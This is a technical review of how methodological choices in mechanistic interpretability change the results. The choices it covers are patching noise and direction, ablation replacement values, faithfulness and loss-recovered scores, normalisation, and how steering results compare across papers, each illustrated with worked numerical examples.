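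The strength of the noise can also change the results. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, using a fast approximation to patching. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and their overlap was most variable at about 0.2. Two papers that both report "Gaussian noise" may therefore find different components just because they used different amplitudes.

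### When different scores agree

The choice of score can also change which tokens appear to matter more. In their experiment on facts, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect only when measured by probability.

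Scores should agree better when patches have small effects. A small change Δ in logit difference changes the two-way probability by about p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the probability before the patch. For a single prompt, p(1 − p) is the same for every component, so small effects keep the same ranking. Consistent with this, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measured the error of a gradient-based shortcut for patching in Pythia-410M and found that, for small changes, the relative errors measured in probability and log-probability differed by at most 0.03%.

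*Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B whether it used KL divergence or the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. It compared the maps by eye on only one task, so it could easily have missed a head near a detection threshold.

Several recent papers use the logit difference, including *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which cites Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses it alongside the log-probability of each answer. The log-probabilities help readers see whether a patch made the right answer more likely or only made the wrong one less likely.

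### One layer or a window of layers

Patching a window means restoring several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda tested whether a window's effect equals the sum of its layers' individual effects. They corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues had, and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

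Part of the excess can come from measuring effects in probability. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is −4, patching either of two layers adds 2, and patching both adds 4. The joint effect on the logit difference equals the sum of the individual effects. In two-way probability, however, patching either layer alone raises "Paris" from 1.8% to 11.9%, a gain of 10 points, while patching both raises it to 50%, a gain of 48 points, which is 2.4 times the sum.

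But measuring effects by probability cannot be the only cause, because restoring a window of layers typically had an effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects across the scores and corruption methods. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or that the layers jointly compute something none can compute alone. They recommend patching single layers first.

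LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, shows a similar joint effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored the attention part of layer 0 together with the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 and recovered 0.943 of the effect. Restoring all of layers 0 to 8 gave 0.936, and either part alone gave less. Patching only the attention part or only the MLPs would therefore underestimate their joint effect. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches single layers as well as windows of two and four layers, which makes it easier to separate local effects from joint ones.

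### Restoring is not the reverse of inserting

Zhang and Nanda's experiments all use denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Noising does the opposite, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component.

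This example has two components, A and B, and the same clean and corrupted logit differences of 4 and −2. In an AND circuit, the model reaches 4 only if both components carry clean information. In an OR circuit, either one is enough. In the additive circuit, A contributes 4 to the gap and B contributes 2. For insertion, the table gives the share of the gap that the patch destroys, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

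| Circuit | Restore A | Restore B | Insert corrupted A | Insert corrupted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A study that only restores clean activations would miss both parts of the AND circuit, and one that only inserts corrupted activations would miss both parts of the OR circuit. OR circuits occur in practice because some heads take over when others fail. This backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so insertion would still show the remaining 30%.

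In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both insertion and restoration to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They used the label AND for connections found only by insertion, OR for those found only by restoration, and additive for those found by both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the KL divergence. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The labels depend on both searches returning about the same number of connections, because a longer list from one direction would make some additive connections look like AND or OR connections.

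The order of the layers also affects which components appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. In a corrupted run, restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head fails, because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting a corrupted activation at either one breaks the answer.

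Restoration can also lead researchers to misidentify what a component does. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts whose examples contradict each other. Restoring a clean activation in a head that detects the contradiction removes the contradiction, so the answer recovers even if that head plays no part in resolving it.

### When is a disagreement informative?

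These discrepancies may arise because different choices measure different things, which is clearly true of the corrupted prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word, the letter or both. A component that tracks only the letter should respond when the letter changes but not when only the word does. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", and separately swaps the symbol and the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. A benchmark can avoid the problem by fixing the corrupted prompts for everyone, as MIB does according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

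*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without corrupted prompts, by looking for patterns in the model's gradients that persist across paraphrases. This method did about as well as patching-based methods, or better, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But the paper tests the ranking by replacing the top components' activations with corrupted ones, so the evaluation still depends on the choice of corrupted prompt.

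The reply works less well when noise breaks the model or a probability is already too low to fall further, because the experiment then partly fails to measure what the researcher intended. The reply also does not cover differences due to chance. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated the search for a circuit, changing nothing else. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either one.

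Overlap alone can mislead, as results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of completing a later year show. Patching with average activations gave a circuit of 28 connections, and patching with activations from a corrupted prompt gave 16. The reported overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. Combining the prompts' scores by their median instead of their sum then gave a circuit of 10 connections, only three of which were in the first circuit. Yet all three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts.

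A better test is to run each circuit under the conditions that produced the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this in five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The 75 circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one frequency range also helped in the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of corrupted input in protein models and also found that the choice affected circuit size more than the mechanism.

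*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for prompt wording. It extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 samples of the same task, found little overlap between templates, and takes this to mean that the model really uses different circuits. The model could do so even if token frequency makes no difference, because a new template can change the positions of the relevant words. But the results from Pythia show that low overlap does not establish this by itself. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether the computations also differ.

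## How much of an ablation result comes from the replacement value and the score?

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. This share depends on the circuit, but also on what replaces the ablated activations and how the researchers convert the model's outputs into a percentage. In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, these choices can lower the published score of 87% or raise it above 100%.

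### What each replacement removes

Suppose a component outputs a single number, 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half. Later layers might use the average of 10 to predict a name, and the deviation of 1 up or down to determine which name. The last column gives the average squared change that each ablation makes to this output.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Information removed | Squared change |
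|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything, including what is the same on all prompts | 101 |
| Mean | average over a dataset | whatever varies across the dataset | 1 |
| Resample | output on a randomly drawn prompt | the same, but it inserts information about the other prompt | 2 |
| Counterfactual | output on a matched prompt with the key detail changed | only what differs between the two prompts | 4, if the output always differs |
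| Noise | original output plus random noise | some of everything, depending on the noise | 1, for noise with standard deviation 1 |
| Optimal | the constant that harms the model's predictions least | whatever varies across the dataset | 1, if harm grows with the squared change |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation deletes information about the prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. In the example, resampling inserts the wrong name half the time, and zero ablation inserts a value that later layers don't normally receive. Both can make a component look more important than the information it carries would justify.

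The activation never takes the mean value of 10 either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can push a model into unfamiliar states and remove variation it relies on, but uses it anyway and accepts the loss of rigour. Its circuits found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces an irrelevant activation with any value it takes on the training text.

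### Seven studies, seven methods

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such test:

- the units into which the researcher divides the model, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate a node, an edge or a path;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- the direction, which means either damaging a clean run or repairing a corrupted one;
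- the set to change, which is either the circuit or everything outside it.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes only what one chosen component receives, and ablating a path affects one chain of components. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies published between 2020 and 2023, and no two made the same six choices:

| Subject of the study | Units | Part | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
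|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | node | resample | all | repair | circuit |
| Factual recall | layers | node | resample | specific | repair | circuit |
| Indirect objects | heads | node | mean | specific | damage | outside |
| Automated circuit discovery | heads, MLPs | edge | resample | all | damage | outside |
| Python docstrings | heads | node | resample | all | repair | circuit |
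| Completing a later year | heads, MLPs | path | resample | all | damage | outside |
| Athletes' sports | heads, MLPs | path | resample | specific | damage | outside |

In this table, "resample" includes values from matched prompts. Two of the studies used different methods to find a circuit and to test it, and the table lists the methods used for testing. The indirect-object study searched with paths but tested with nodes, and the docstring study searched at specific positions but tested at all of them.

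### One circuit, many scores

The indirect-object study replaced the output of each head outside its circuit with that head's average output on prompts containing three unrelated names. It then divided the remaining logit difference by the full model's, which gave 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in a different way.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at the specified token positions gave a median score well above 100%, even though this version is closest to the circuit the original study described. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Prompts in which the repeated name came first scored higher.

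The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average. The original study used about seven for each sentence template. The component that outputs 9 or 11 suggests why this matters. Replacing its output with the average of n randomly drawn outputs gives an expected squared change of

1 + 1/n.

Compared with replacing an activation by its exact mean, the expected squared change is 2 times as large when the average uses a single prompt, which is the same as resampling, 1.14 times as large with seven prompts and 1.01 times with a hundred. An average over few prompts therefore keeps some information about those prompts. If harm grows with the squared change, this would explain why larger sets raise the score and why resampling lowers it.

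The replacement value can also change how hard the task is. In the study of athletes, Pythia-2.8B has to choose between three sports. Miller and colleagues found that replacing all its activations with averages gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Resampling is a harder test than mean ablation because the circuit has to overcome evidence for a wrong sport as well as supply the right one.

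A tiny transformer compiled from a known program shows that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement value. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier work judged three resampling-based search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the resampling circuit and had all three ablate edges, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

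They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted. This is a good reason to choose the replacement to fit the question, but it does not account for differences caused by a small averaging set.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose one replacement for every task. They replace a component's output with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones:

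a* = argmin over a of E[loss(model with a, original model)].

The constant is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other prompt-independent replacement can give a lower expected loss, because a random replacement does no better on average than the best single value. Any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

On the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the importance that the other methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from the replacement. The replacement also changed how components ranked. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

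For circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave 88% less loss than resampling, 62% less than mean ablation and 32% less than counterfactual ablation. The advantages over resampling and mean ablation follow largely from the definition of optimal ablation, but the advantage over counterfactual ablation does not, because a counterfactual value depends on the prompt and can preserve useful information about it.

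The replacement also affects how good the hand-built indirect-object circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-built one had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-built circuit came from careful study of the model. Their argument assumes the circuit is roughly right, which a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

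Optimal ablation also changes the result of causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery for any five-layer window under noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15–23, where attention seems to matter little, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The fitted constant gives a clearer contrast between layers, but there is no known correct answer to check it against.

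Replacing a component's output with a fitted constant measures how well the rest of the model can perform without the component's information about the prompt. This does not measure how much the intact model relies on the part of the output that is the same for every prompt, because the fitted constant can replace that part or even improve on it.

### The averaging problem

Even with a fixed replacement, researchers can average circuit scores in the same two ways as patching effects. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone gives 1.5 and 2.5. The circuit recovers 150% on the first prompt and 50% on the second:

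mean of ratios = (150% + 50%) / 2 = 100%,

ratio of means = (1.5 + 2.5) / (1 + 5) = 67%.

The first method gives the circuit a perfect score, although it is off by half on both prompts. The second gives more weight to prompts where the full model has a large logit difference. It also lets errors cancel, since circuit values of 3 and 3 would score 100%.

The indirect-object study used the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The ratio of means is therefore safer as a single figure, but a reader also needs the spread across prompts to know whether the circuit works on most of them.

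### Which result counts as zero?

A percentage also needs a zero point. The indirect-object study set it at a logit difference of zero. Many later papers, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), instead use the score of the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated).

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 75%. If the replacement values instead come from prompts with the opposite answer and the fully ablated model scores −4, faithfulness is 87.5% for the same circuit score. In practice, the new replacement values would usually also change the circuit's score.

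*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardises this calculation. It fixes the counterfactual prompts and measures faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Two scores summarise the curve of f against size. CPR is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be an excellent 1.5 but CMD would be a poor 0.5. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, CPR is more useful for finding components that help the model, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

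Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range. A method that recovered nothing at 50% of the edges and everything at 100% would have a CMD of 0.75, about what random circuits scored.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer. If four components contribute +3, −2.5, +2 and +1.5 to a logit difference of 4, adding them in order of absolute size gives faithfulness values of 0.75, 0.13, 0.63 and 1, whose average distance from 1 is 0.38. Adding the harmful component last gives 0.75, 1.25, 1.63 and 1, whose average distance is 0.28. In this example, the second method does better on CMD even though it ranks the second-largest component last, which is contrary to the purpose that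 Mueller and colleagues give CMD.

The replacement values used to test circuits can also favour one way of finding them. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues ran the same search algorithm with three kinds of replacement. CMD was 0.03 for counterfactual values, 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. They had expected counterfactual values to do best, because the benchmark tests every circuit with them. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could compare edges directly, counterfactual values did worst. Their score for ranking true edges above false ones was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. The gap is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that much of the advantage on the main benchmark came from searching and testing with the same replacement. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the optimal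 constants separately from the circuit to save computation, so they did not fully test Li and Janson's method.

### Loss recovered

Scores for SAEs have the same problem. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures the loss with an SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations and defines the usual score as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zero ablation − normal loss).

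An SAE that always outputs zero therefore scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.2:

| What defines 0% | Loss at 0% | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the residual stream | 13.0 | 98% |
| Mean ablation of the residual stream | 8.0 | 96% |
| Zero ablation of one MLP's output | 3.5 | 60% |

The added loss is 0.2 in every row. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Removing one MLP's output does much less damage, so an SAE for that MLP would look far worse even if it added no more loss.

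In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but the resulting loss was that expected from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper recommends reporting this compute equivalent, which requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the model family. Reporting the three losses is simpler and lets readers calculate the score with any other baseline.

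Zero ablation is still a common baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use it to define loss recovered. Comparisons between SAEs at the same site in the same model are still valid if the evaluation text is the same, because the denominator is then fixed, but comparisons across layers or models are not.

### Fixed or recomputed normalisation

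An ablation changes the norm of the residual stream, so a researcher has to decide whether the next normalisation should recompute its scale or keep the scale from the unablated run.

Suppose the stream before the final normalisation is (6, 8), and the first entry supports the right answer. The stream has length 10, so scaling it to length one turns the 6 into 0.60. A head wrote 2 of that 6, and removing its output leaves (4, 8), which has length 8.94. Dividing by the original length gives a first entry of 4/10 = 0.40, a drop of 0.20, while recomputing the length gives 4/8.94 = 0.45, a drop of 0.15. Recomputing therefore makes the head's measured contribution about a quarter smaller. If a head's output had been cancelling other parts of the stream, removing it would lengthen the stream, and recomputing would shrink everything else.

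*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect across several models, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. On average, rescaling offset about 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. The paper limited each measurement to between 0% and 100%, so cases where rescaling made the damage worse counted as zero, and the average may be somewhat too high.

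Backup heads can also compensate for removed heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. To find backups automatically, they ranked every head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. The probability that a true backup ranked above another head was 0.941 with a recomputed scale and 0.983 with a fixed one. Recomputing the scale had made some unrelated heads look like backups: when it was fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, but the average increase for other heads fell below zero.

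Recomputing the scale is appropriate for measuring how the model's output changes when a component is missing, while keeping it fixed is better for measuring what the component itself contributed. If a paper reports only "the effect of ablating head 9.6", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

### When a finding survives a change of ablation

Some findings hold under several replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that, given sums whose answers are all one too high, continues the pattern. Ablating a group of heads made it return to ordinary addition whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each problem.

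Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested a broader set of claims on six tasks in five models. They built circuits either from heads and whole MLPs or from individual MLP neurons, and used two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to score the units. They measured how necessary a circuit was by comparing it with a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / normal accuracy.

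Their specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They first used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments using means over corrupted prompts as the replacement values.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
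| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The main result holds under both replacements. Circuits of heads and MLPs are hardly specific to their task, and neuron circuits are much more specific. This agreement is probably due in part to the measures, which both subtract one ablation's damage from another's and so cancel some of the harm done by the replacement itself. Individual results were less stable. For example, the necessity of RelP neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 0.49 to 0.36 under mean ablation.

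For circuits of heads and MLPs, the scoring method mattered far more than the replacement value. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP reduced necessity from 0.56 to 0.11. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found by either, less than the 56% shared by EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Smaller effects are more sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for copying common and rare tokens, and found that circuits worked slightly better on the frequency range they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resampling, but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. They conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation, which supports their view that the circuits share one mechanism.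 But the circuits' shared core, which worked well in their main tests, fails under mean ablation, with an accuracy of at most 0.5% in models with 410 million parameters or more.

An ablation can also produce a high faithfulness score by removing interference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated its tests of language circuits in a 3B Llama model with zero ablation. On several languages, a comparison set of "Near-zero" heads was the most faithful when only those heads were kept, but removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit. Keeping a set and removing it are separate tests, and a circuit should pass both. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes a similar approach to replacement values, measuring the same heads under removal and both directions of patching without assuming that one circuit will suit all three.

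### Chinese and English neurons

How researchers choose what to ablate can matter as much as the replacement value. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. They ranked the neurons for each language, set the top fraction to zero and measured the change in loss on 12 new sentences in each language.

They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were zero. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. They then ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language than for the other, and retested nine of the models. This time, ablating each language's neurons hurt that language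 significantly more than the other in seven of the nine.

Wu, Zhao and Chen say that the asymmetry "flips", but equal counts mean only that it disappeared. The evidence supports their more cautious conclusion, that most models have some language-specific neurons but the apparent difference between languages depends on the ranking.

The original asymmetry might also reflect how sensitive each language is to damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese selectivity was +9.8 and English selectivity was −0.7. Suppose ablating either set of neurons hurts that set's own language by an extra s and hurts Chinese by an extra b. Then s + b = 9.8 and s − b = −0.7, so s = 4.55 and b = 5.25. The two sets would be equally selective, and the asymmetry would arise entirely because Chinese is more sensitive. Wu, Zhao and Chen compared each set with an equal number of random neurons, but this would not remove b if random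 neurons hardly affect either language. Adding the two selectivities does cancel b, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models.

The first ranking also depends on a replacement value. Suppose one neuron always outputs 5 and has a gradient of 0.1 on Chinese text. Another outputs 2 on Chinese and 0 on English, with a gradient of 0.2 on Chinese. The estimated effects of setting each to zero on Chinese text are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first neuron ranks higher. If the replacement is instead each neuron's average over equal amounts of both languages, the estimates are 0 and 0.2, and the second neuron ranks higher. Wu, Zhao and Chen used only zero ablation and suggest mean ablation as a further check. That check should use the mean in the ranking as well as in the ablation.

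## When is a comparison between two papers meaningful?

How closely two experiments must match depends on which claim a reader wants to compare. For example, two steering papers can both report that a vector makes a model refuse more often, yet their results may not show which model was easier to steer.

| Claim | What must match or be convertible |
|---|---|
| An effect exists | Nothing, if both papers find it. If one does not, it must have tried the settings that worked in the other. |
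| The effect is positive or negative | The reference point, what counts as positive, and scores that rise and fall together |
| One method beats another within a study | Nothing outside the study |
| A method in one study beats a method in another | Model, task, score and the effort spent on tuning |
| The effect has a certain size | Everything in the row above, plus strength, layer, token positions and any replacement value |

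### From existence to size

Whether an effect exists is the easiest claim to compare across papers, because a positive result at any strength is enough. Each paper still has to rule out luck and general damage. Raj accepts a steering effect only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above zero on new questions, after fixing the layer and coefficient. If a setting fails, Raj does not search for another. Two papers that meet such a standard both show that steering works, even if they use different units.

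A paper that finds no effect is harder to compare. Many of Da Silva and colleagues' function vectors failed only at the default settings, so a paper that used only those settings could have reported the same failures without contradicting their findings.

The sign of an effect can depend on the metric used to measure it. In GPT-2 small, one attention head hurt the correct answer when Zhang and Nanda measured logit difference and helped it when they measured probability. The shape of an effect can also depend on how researchers select components. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen found neurons that track the size of a number in all 17 of their models. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily, because a neuron that peaks at a middle value has a weak linear correlation.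 When they used a ranking that allowed for curves, they found peaked neurons in every model. Two papers that rank neurons differently could therefore give different but correct descriptions of the same model's number neurons.

Rankings within one study avoid most of these problems if every method gets a suitable range of strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors taken from probes. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe vectors needed coefficients about 20 times as large for a comparable effect. Testing both methods at any single coefficient would have made one look much worse than it was.

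Rankings across studies are less reliable, even when the studies use the same benchmark. AxBench found that SAE features steered poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to help choose and label features. On AxBench's scoring scale, these features came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, but still scored below prompting.

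Jørgensen and Hansen also retested 100 random features with their original labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so the two test procedures are probably comparable. But the concepts were different, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. If LoRA would also have scored higher on the new ones, SAEs are further behind LoRA than the comparison suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen describe tuning the strength for each feature as another change, but AxBench had already tuned it for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement.

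Trends with model size are rankings too. Billa found 5 of 23 concepts steerable in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 9 in a 6.9-billion-parameter one, while Wu, Zhao and Chen found no significant trend in Qwen3. These results do not conflict, because the studies used different models, units and scores. The rise in Pythia is also weak evidence of a trend. Even if no concept stopped being steerable, so that only four changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

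Effect sizes are the hardest to compare, though they can be compared within one model. Wu, Zhao and Chen ran Qwen3-32B at two levels of numerical precision and got average effects of 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping intervals. They also report 22.9 for Gemma-2-27B and 4.5 for Llama-70B, using the same units and score. Gemma is not necessarily five times as steerable, since a difference in log-probability can be larger simply because a model's logits are more spread out, and the coarse grid of strengths may have suited one model better.

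### The criterion of Yao, Li and Liu

Matching settings is not enough if two papers measure different kinds of things. According to Yao and colleagues, two claims are directly comparable only if they concern the same kind of object and treat the same changes of coordinates as irrelevant. The object may be a vector with a length, a direction without one, or a subspace. A change of coordinates rewrites all activations in terms of other axes or another scale. Yao and colleagues consider three sets of changes, each of which includes the one before:

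| Changes treated as irrelevant | What still has a fixed value |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Norms, distances and intervention sizes, as well as everything below |
| The same, plus uniform rescaling | Cosines and angles between steering vectors, as well as everything below |
| Any invertible linear change, plus shifts | Which vectors lie in a common subspace, and its dimension |

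The steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying all activations by ten turns them into (10, 0) and (10, 10), which leaves the cosine unchanged but raises the second vector's norm from 1.4 to 14. Stretching only the first axis of the original vectors by ten instead gives (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the cosine rises to 0.995. Readers can therefore compare cosines, but not norms, across papers that treat overall scale as irrelevant.

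Suppose someone multiplies a transformer's token vectors, and everything its layers write into the residual stream, by ten. Normalisation removes the factor, so the predictions stay the same apart from tiny numerical effects. A steering vector of length one now needs a coefficient ten times as large to have the same effect, but its relative strength is unchanged. By Yao and colleagues' standard, only the relative strength describes the model itself, because the raw coefficient depends on how the model is written down.

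Yao and colleagues' main example is the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, which added one vector at full length and also projected it out, removing its direction from the activations. Suppose an activation is (6, 8), and two papers find refusal vectors of (2, 0) and (4, 0). Projecting out either vector gives (0, 8), but adding the first to the activation gives (8, 8) and adding the second gives (10, 8). The papers therefore agree on projection and differ on addition, because only addition depends on the vector's length. Arditi and colleagues reported both interventions as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that this conclusion is stronger than either result supports.

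Probes and steering vectors are also different kinds of objects, although they have the same number of entries. If all activations become ten times larger, a difference of means also becomes ten times larger, but a probe's weights must become ten times smaller to give the same output. Moving the activations by the same relative amount then requires the same coefficient as before for the difference of means, but one 100 times as large for the raw probe weights. If *When is Your LLM Steerable?* used unscaled probe weights, its factor of 20 may partly reflect this difference in scale.

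One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that this fact is only about those weights and the training run that produced them. To make a broader claim, a researcher has to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

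In attention, the cosine similarity between two keys can change without affecting the model's output. Attention multiplies a query vector by a key vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. Multiplying the first entry of every query by ten and dividing the first entry of every key by ten leaves this total unchanged. But the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Most current models encode word positions in a way that restricts such changes, but Yao and colleagues show that enough of them remain to alter the cosine similarity between keys.

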